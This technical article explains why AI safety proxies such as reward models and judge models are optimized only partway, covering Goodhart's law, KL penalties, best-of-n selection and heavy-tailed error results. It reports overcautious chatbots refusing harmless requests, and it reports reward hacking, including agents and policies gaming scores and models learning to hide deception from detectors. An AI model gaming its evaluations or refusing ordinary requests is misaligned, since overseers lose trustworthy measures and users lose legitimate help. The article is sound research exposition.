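# Optimizing a safety proxy only partway: early stopping, KL penalties, capped selection and threshold targets

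## Proxies, targets and the case for optimizing only partway

Nobody can measure directly whether an AI system will behave safely in every situation, so developers train and test their models against safety proxies, which are scores that stand in for safe behaviour. A proxy score may come from a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer), from a detector that flags deception, or from the pass rate on an evaluation. The safe behaviour is the target. Training a model towards a better proxy score usually improves the target at first. Later the improvement tends to stop, and sometimes the target gets worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Optimizing partway means stopping near the point where the target stops improving.

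Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be honest, meaning that it does not state things it holds to be false. The company cannot look up what the chatbot holds to be false, so it uses a second language model as a judge to rate each answer for honesty from 0 to 10. It then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The judge's rating is the safety proxy, and the target is honest conduct across all the chatbot's later conversations.

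In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions. For a chatbot, it is the probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the chatbot before the honesty training, which the company already trusts in most respects and does not want to stray far from. Optimization pressure is how strongly training, or selection among candidates, has pushed towards a high rating. It increases with more training steps, or when the company keeps the best-rated of a hundred drafts instead of the best of two.

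Because the judge's rating steers the training, the company needs other evidence that honesty has improved, such as a held-out measure, which measures the target but plays no part in the training signal. One candidate is MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes it as eliciting the model's beliefs to separate honesty from factual accuracy, so a chatbot that is sincerely wrong does not count as lying. MASK is still a proxy for honesty. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI cannot be measured directly at all, since nobody can safely place the system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does.

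### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Here "target" means the number that people chase, which is the proxy in the honesty example. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the familiar wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

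A proxy can work early and fail late because optimization pressure changes the kinds of answers the chatbot gives. At low pressure its highest-rated answers are mostly good, because they resemble the answers on which the judge's ratings are reliable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that stronger pressure shifts the policy towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, makes the more general point that typical outputs avoid this failure, while optimizing too hard leads outside the typical range. The damage therefore depends on the amount of pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the same reason for considering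 the problem especially serious in AI.

The adage does not settle how bad things get. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as the proxy is pushed without limit. They distinguish four outcomes:

- The proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.
- The proxy stops being informative among the top scores, but the goal reaches its maximum anyway.
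- The goal stays short of its maximum.
- The goal falls to its minimum.

The case for stopping partway depends heavily on what fully optimizing the proxy would do to the goal. If the goal would still reach its maximum, stopping early only gives up improvement, but if it would fall to its minimum, some limit is necessary. Which of these happens depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and how they relate to the goal.

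### Overoptimization and overfitting

Overoptimization is easy to mistake for overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two. An overfitted model scores worse on fresh data than on its training data, by the same measure. In overoptimization, the model's scores improve on fresh data too, but the measure stops tracking what the developer wanted.

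For the honesty chatbot the difference would look like this:

| | Judge's rating, training prompts | Judge's rating, new prompts | Honesty on a held-out measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted chatbot | high | low | little improved |
| Overoptimized chatbot | high | high | worse than at its peak |

Testing a chatbot on prompts it has never seen, a standard precaution, therefore detects overfitting but not overoptimization. Adding more training prompts also helps against overfitting, but it does little for a chatbot whose judge rewards the wrong thing on every prompt.

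*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case close to the example. A judge model graded a system's written rationales while an automated optimizer rewrote the system's prompt. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer arrived at a prompt that added a rigid preamble full of them to every rationale. The ratings rose even though the preamble was meaningless, and the optimizer had broken no rule. Ratings on new test cases would presumably have been just as high, since the preamble works on any case.

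Optimizing a safety score can make a model overcautious rather than dishonest. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that refused harmless requests because of single words. Asked how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for closing a program, such a model would refuse, saying it could not help harm a living being. Training for refusals had gone too far, but Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' data guidelines set the balance that the models learned.

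The two failures are less distinct than the table suggests. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, which is reasonable because accuracy on the training set is a proxy for accuracy on new data. A judge can also be overfitted before any model is optimized against it. In the same 2026 account of judge models, the developers tuned a judge until it agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of a 15-directory subset, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. A chatbot trained on such a judge would inherit errors that did not show up in the tuning results.

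In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a chatbot against only one of them, using the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check is easy to run but can miss some problems, because two reward models trained on the same kind of data will share some blind spots, and a chatbot that exploits a shared blind spot scores well on both.

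### Three things to do with a safety score

A developer who has a safety score can maximize it, keep it only for checking, or optimize it partway.

Maximizing a good proxy yields the most benefit, and developers already do something close to this when they train chatbots on human or AI ratings to make them helpful and harmless. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) takes the mostly good conduct of current models as a sign that training on proxies has worked so far. The risk is that the target declines without the developer noticing. The developer also loses the score as evidence, because after hard training on the judge, an honest chatbot and one that has learned to please the judge would both get high ratings.

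Keeping the score out of training preserves that evidence. The essay illustrates this with an example from Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10 of every 100 training recipes produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who trains a model with each recipe and discards those that fail is left with 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains with a penalty for failing the test, and the test is easy to get around, nearly every model learns to pass and the chance stays at about 10%.

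The example partly assumes its conclusion, because it stipulates a test that training can easily circumvent. If the test were hard to fool, training on it could do better than filtering. With filtering, the developer discards 82 of the 100 models and still cannot tell which half of the remaining 18 to trust. Filtering also doesn't make any individual model more honest, so that improvement has to come from something else.

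Optimizing partway is a compromise between these. The company trains the chatbot on the judge's rating for as long as the rating and honesty rise together, and stops while the judge can still rate the answers reliably. This gives up any further improvement a good judge could have delivered, and makes the judge less useful as a check. The harder problem is knowing when to stop. The judge's rating rises both before and after honesty peaks, so the company has to locate the peak with a held-out measure or some theory of the judge's errors. If it has several scores, it can also train on some and reserve the rest, as the essay recommends. For the chatbot, that would mean training partway on the judge and not training on MASK.

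A separate, sharper dispute is over whether a deception detector should ever be among the scores used for training, because a model trained against one may learn to hide its deception.

### KL divergence

Stopping partway calls for some way to say how far a model has moved. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimized policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference policy. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two, then average these logarithms, weighting each answer by how often the optimized policy gives it:

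KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero.

Suppose the chatbot gets a question it cannot answer and can only admit ignorance or guess. The reference policy admits ignorance half the time. After honesty training, the chatbot does so 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

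Now suppose the chatbot learns a trick instead. It starts opening its answers with a stock declaration of its own honesty, which the judge rewards, and the share of answers with this opening goes from 1% to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8 nats, ten times as much. The rarer a behaviour was in the reference policy, the more KL divergence it takes to make it common, so a limit on KL divergence restricts rare behaviour most. Many tricks are rare in the reference policy, but some are not. If it had already used the opening in 30% of its answers, the move to 90% would take only about 0.8 nats, and a limit loose enough for ordinary improvement might well allow it.

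KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than picking the best of several samples to produce both the gains and the later losses. A figure such as "5 nats" is therefore useful for comparing two runs of one method but can mislead when comparing different methods.

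### Four ways of stopping

Developers have four main ways to stop partway:

1. Early stopping ends the training at a chosen step, before the point where the developer expects the target to decline.
2. A divergence penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence from the reference policy; a close relative, the divergence budget, fixes the largest divergence allowed.
3. Capped selection leaves the model's weights alone and limits how hard the developer selects among its outputs, for instance by keeping the best of four drafts and never the best of a thousand.
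4. A threshold target treats some score as good enough, say 8 out of 10 from the honesty judge, and gives no credit for anything above it.

### Why the question is pressing now

This mattered less when a research team might try a dozen training methods in a month. AI agents now run hundreds of such experiments, guided by an automated score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the possible improvement. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. They also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas in production training, the gain was within the noise.

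Later results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents proposed 1,601 methods against ten failures such as deception and sycophancy, and the top method for each failure also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw. Anthropic reports in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. It adds that even its multi-turn audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

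Each of those methods trained a model for only about 30 minutes. Most of the optimization pressure came from the search, which picked the best of roughly 150 scored attempts for a given failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection biases the winner's score upwards. Stopping each training run early would not limit the pressure from the search.

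## How the target rises and falls as a proxy is optimized

A developer who wants to stop near the target's peak needs some idea of how the target rises and falls with optimization pressure, whether that pressure comes from training or from choosing among many attempts. Plotting this curve requires measuring, at each level of pressure, the KL divergence from the reference policy and, as in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the average true reward of the optimized outputs.

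The divergence is easy to calculate, but the true reward is expensive to measure because people have to judge the answers, and the effects are small enough that a reliable curve needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a model to judge the answers instead.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Their stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, whose score they defined as the target. They sampled pairs of answers from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations and labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept 10% for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained the proxies only on which answer won each comparison, not on the gold scores.

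They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They scored the answers with the gold model at each level of optimization, shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled them so that the gold scores had a variance of one.

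One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer the proxy ranked highest was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score on one question varies erratically, and a smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

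### The fitted curves and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the averages well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains erode.

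The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A chart caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals bd. It returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

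The paper shows a and b only as points on charts, but its sample sizes are enough for an example. The divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, and is about 6 nats at n = 1,000 (d ≈ 2.43) and about 10 nats at n = 60,000 (d ≈ 3.16). Suppose a proxy peaks at n = 1,000. The score at distance d is then the peak score times 1 − (d/2.43 − 1)². At n = 60,000 the score is 91% of the peak, so taking sixty times as many samples would lose only about a tenth of the gain. A developer who stopped at half the peak distance, or n ≈ 11, would have 75% of the gain.

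The same calculation for both formulas gives the share of the peak gain that is left at various distances:

| d, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore err toward too little optimization. Using a quarter of the KL at the peak loses 15% to 25% of the gain, while using four times that KL loses 39% of the gain in reinforcement learning and all of it in best-of-n.

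### How much to trust the formulas

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is more doubtful at small distances because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and they say it probably fails there. They also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, so a developer cannot work out a and b by watching the proxy.

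Other papers have found similar curves. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports the same trends with open models from the Pythia family, though the experimenters added 25% label noise because overoptimization was hard to observe with the amount of best-of-n sampling they could run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so I think this is weak evidence for the logarithm.

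The true reward does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of selection can do harm. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward may instead improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

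Gao and colleagues explain only tentatively why the gold score fell in their experiment. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimization then partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain. That fraction is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, or half if the two variances are equal. The gold score still rises at every level of optimization, so this kind of noise cannot cause a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and hence most of b, to the shift towards answers that were rare in the proxy's training data, such as ever longer ones when the proxy has learned to reward length. When a LessWrong reader doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, they replied that one kind of noise can be separated out cleanly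 but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Overoptimization may also be worse in practice than these curves show. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas human labellers sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues add that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

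### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, the target peaks later and higher. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak distance depends exponentially on a/b, so a small change in b can move the peak a lot. For example, with made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the target peaks at 7.4 nats with a score of 1.36. Reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the score to 1.79.

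More data also helps, though Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. If so, developers would have an easy way to predict how far they can optimize a given proxy.

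The size of the policy made little difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is surprising because a stronger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. I think the result is weak reassurance about much more capable systems, because only two policy sizes were compared, and Gao and colleagues say that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately and that the trends may not hold for models that are.

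Retraining the proxy along the way should also help. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and retrains the proxy before each one, the reinforcement learning formula gains an extra term, b d ln k. Taken literally, the new formula puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. That is unrealistic for large k, because it assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the formula holds over very short distances, where it probably does not.

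### Equal KL is not equal pressure

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need separate formulas because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the reference policy has already written, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the same KL, a best-of-n policy may therefore be past its peak on the target while a policy trained by reinforcement learning is still improving, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning too early.

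The proxy score is a better measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Plotted against it, the gold scores of the two methods look much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaks at a higher gold score.

Even for a perfectly optimized policy, KL divergence alone does not determine the gain in reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers the policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty, and proves that its gain in reward equals the weight of the penalty times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The square root of the KL divergence gives only an upper bound on the gain.

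### How far the data can carry the optimization

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) addresses the missing rule for data. The largest gain that M comparisons can support within a divergence budget K grows as the square root of min(ln M, K). When K is small, extra data adds little, and once K passes roughly ln M, extra optimization adds little.

They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The reference policy picks among the relevant responses without regard to reward, and the optimized policy picks after seeing the M comparisons. The model then gives an upper limit:

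gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof treats the two limits separately. The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. The average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old distribution. The proof sets f to t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some t > 0. The reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This bound holds for every positive t and is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

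M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They use all the comparisons on about √(2M) responses, comparing every pair to get a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest ranked. Choosing one out of e^K uses at most K nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For large K and M, it gets within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, the same argument works with each response's share of wins in place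 of the exact ranking.

This also explains why the curves that Gao and colleagues measured rise at first roughly in proportion to √KL. The model suggests that the constant a in best-of-n is at most about √2 when gold scores have a standard deviation of one.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a fixed reference policy, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-n at many values of n and recording the highest average gold score. They repeated this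 with exponential tilting, which gives more weight to responses with high proxy scores and approximates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained 94.7% to 96.3%.

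Returns to data clearly diminish steeply, but the exact form is less certain. A line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation in the first of those comparisons, and it fit slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two forms can be told apart for the larger proxies with clean labels, where √(ln M) fits better in the statistical tests.

### A rule for setting the budget

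The KL budget K should therefore grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by about 0.7 nats, and collecting ten times as many justifies raising it by about 2.3. In best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of answers n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons M.

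The extra gain from more comparisons is modest. If one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the data limit with 30,000 comparisons is 6.4 nats, and the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations.

The rule gives only how the budget should change. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so a developer would have to locate the peak once with a held-out measure and adjust from there. Even the rate of change is somewhat uncertain, because the policy that Aouad and colleagues construct saturates at about ln(p√M), which grows half as fast. On that basis, ten times the data would justify only about 1.2 more nats. Their experiment does not resolve this, because they fitted the height of the peak against M, not its position. They also found each peak using the gold model, which a developer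 with a real target cannot do.

The model also doesn't explain the decline. When the proxy is the best possible estimate of reward given the data, as it is in the model, optimizing past the data limit neither helps nor hurts. The model leaves out the systematic errors that cause the decline, so the evidence for the decline is still experimental.

Several other assumptions are unrealistic. Rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses, although a reward model's purpose is to generalize to them. (The parameter p is a crude substitute.) The pairs to compare must be chosen in advance, without using earlier results to pick informative ones. Rewards are also assumed to be normally distributed, but the gold scores were skewed towards low values for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The square-root pattern appeared anyway, which suggests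 that it does not depend closely on the normal distribution. They have not yet tested the pattern with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and their gold model scored answers to ordinary chatbot prompts, about a third of them on coding, rather than anything specific to safety.

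## When pushing on a correlated proxy still helps: the role of extreme errors

Whether the target declines under pressure depends on the proxy's errors, and above all on the largest ones. Write the proxy score U of an answer as its target value V plus an error X:

U = V + X

In the honesty chatbot example, V is how honest an answer is and U is the judge's rating. Both are measured relative to their averages under the reference policy, so V and the error X = U − V each average zero before training.

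Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1. As with the noisy proxy in the previous section, an answer's expected honesty is then half its rating, so stricter selection always raises average honesty. If the company keeps only the best-rated 1% of answers, their average rating is about 3.8 and their average honesty about 1.9. If it keeps only the best 0.01%, the averages are 5.6 and 2.8.

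The rating does become less informative among higher-rated answers. Its correlation with honesty is 0.71 across all answers but only about 0.30 within the highest-rated 1%. A company that checked only those answers might conclude that the judge had stopped working, although a higher rating would still mean more honesty on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign Goodhart. They use "weak" when the target stalls short of its maximum and "strong" when it sinks to its minimum.

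### Heavy-tailed error and the KL divergence

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any gain in the score, however large, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that gain within that divergence. Limiting the KL divergence therefore gives no protection against extreme errors in this case.

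Imagine that one answer in a million happens to trigger a bug in the scoring code and gets a score of one million. Training raises the probability of that answer to one in a thousand. The cost is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats,

and the average proxy score rises by about 1,000. The chatbot still behaves as it did before 99.9% of the time, so its honesty hardly changes.

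The proof generalizes this trick. Suppose we raise the combined probability of all answers that score above some high level t to c/t. The average score then rises by about c or more, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy scores above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises while the gain in average score stays at c. If p = 1/t², for example, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of 0.08 nats at t = 1,000 and only 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, p = e^(−t), the same gain requires about 10 nats at either level.

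Kwa and colleagues also prove the converse, that when a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is capped, the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the cap does. So if honesty is light-tailed, a policy with an enormous proxy score and almost no KL divergence can be at most slightly more honest than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the whole gain in the target disappears, not that the target falls below its starting point.

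The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Under a fixed KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, and the target may grow with them. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a set value, because once a few extreme answers dominate the average score, making those answers more extreme raises the average more than improving the ordinary ones.

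They demonstrated the effect by training a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, adjusting the penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5 nats. The proxy was a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy score passed one billion. They acknowledge that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

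When a judge rates answers from 0 to 10, a model cannot gain much by making a rare, high-scoring answer slightly more likely, since an answer raised to a probability of 0.001 can add at most 0.01 to the average score. Capping a reward model's score would have the same effect, though combining a cap with a KL penalty has its own complications. Another remedy is to limit the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this keeps the proxy gain finite for some heavy tails, though the proof does not extend to power laws.

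### Light-tailed, independent error

Kwa and colleagues show that optimizing a proxy works much better when its error is light-tailed and independent of the target. If training maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, and the target has no upper bound, the target rises without limit as β goes to zero.

The last step of the paper's proof assumes the result, but a direct argument works for tails as light as a normal distribution's. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β) because U = V + X. If V and X are independent, e^(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy favours honest answers exactly as it would if the judge made no errors. The errors only add to the KL divergence.

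In the normal example, where β is the penalty weight, average honesty is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β² nats. Halving β doubles the gain in honesty and quadruples the divergence. Honesty, the target, therefore keeps rising in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

### Selecting above a threshold

The same division appears when the company leaves the chatbot's weights alone and keeps only the answers that score above a threshold t. For independent V and X, Kwa and colleagues prove two results about what happens as t rises:

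- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the target has no upper bound, the average target value of the kept answers rises without limit.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target value returns to where it was before any selection.

The second result needs a condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail, but common heavy-tailed distributions meet it. With a heavy tail, the most likely way to reach a very high score is a single enormous error on an ordinary answer. At a high enough threshold, nearly all the kept answers are ordinary ones with enormous errors.

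The results describe what happens in the limit, but a developer who stops partway needs to know what happens before that. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. They gave the target twice the standard deviation of the error, except for one error distribution whose variance is infinite. With normal errors, the target rose throughout. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and began to decline at an n of about 100 to 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With the infinite-variance errors, selection never helped noticeably. Selection thus usually helped at first despite heavy-tailed errors, but the gains ended at values of n that developers might well use.

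In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a steeper fall. Their target was uniform between 0 and 1, and the error followed a heavy-tailed power law. As the threshold rose, the average target value of the kept answers increased, then dropped sharply and ended at 0.5, its value without selection. During the drop, kept answers with higher scores tended to be worse. This happened because a bad answer needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more it tends to exceed that amount.

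El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from this case that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. This limit is about half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% without going below this limit would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are probably too strict for many proxies, because they assume a bounded target and a power-law error. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a target with a power-law tail thinner than the error's, the decline began only when they kept about one candidate in four million. The error's standard deviation in that simulation was only 1/256 of the target's. If the target's tail is thicker than the error's, the correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates approaches 1.

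### Testing the tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Starling's scores on the chat model's texts are more relevant because a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

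They then searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but the test could easily miss them. A sample of 16,000 texts has less than a 2% chance of including a one-in-a-million answer like the one in the bug example. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The test also measured the proxy's tail, not the error's, although a light-tailed proxy usually means a light-tailed error. It did not cover other kinds of safety proxy, such as deception detectors or scoring programs with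 bugs.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed errors that are independent of the target never cause a decline, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depend on the target, for example because answers with very high errors trigger features in the reward model that people dislike. They also say that the reward models in those experiments may have been heavy-tailed.

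### When the error depends on the target

Dependence does no special harm if V and X are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the proxy score is high, each further unit of proxy score goes with a change in the target of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

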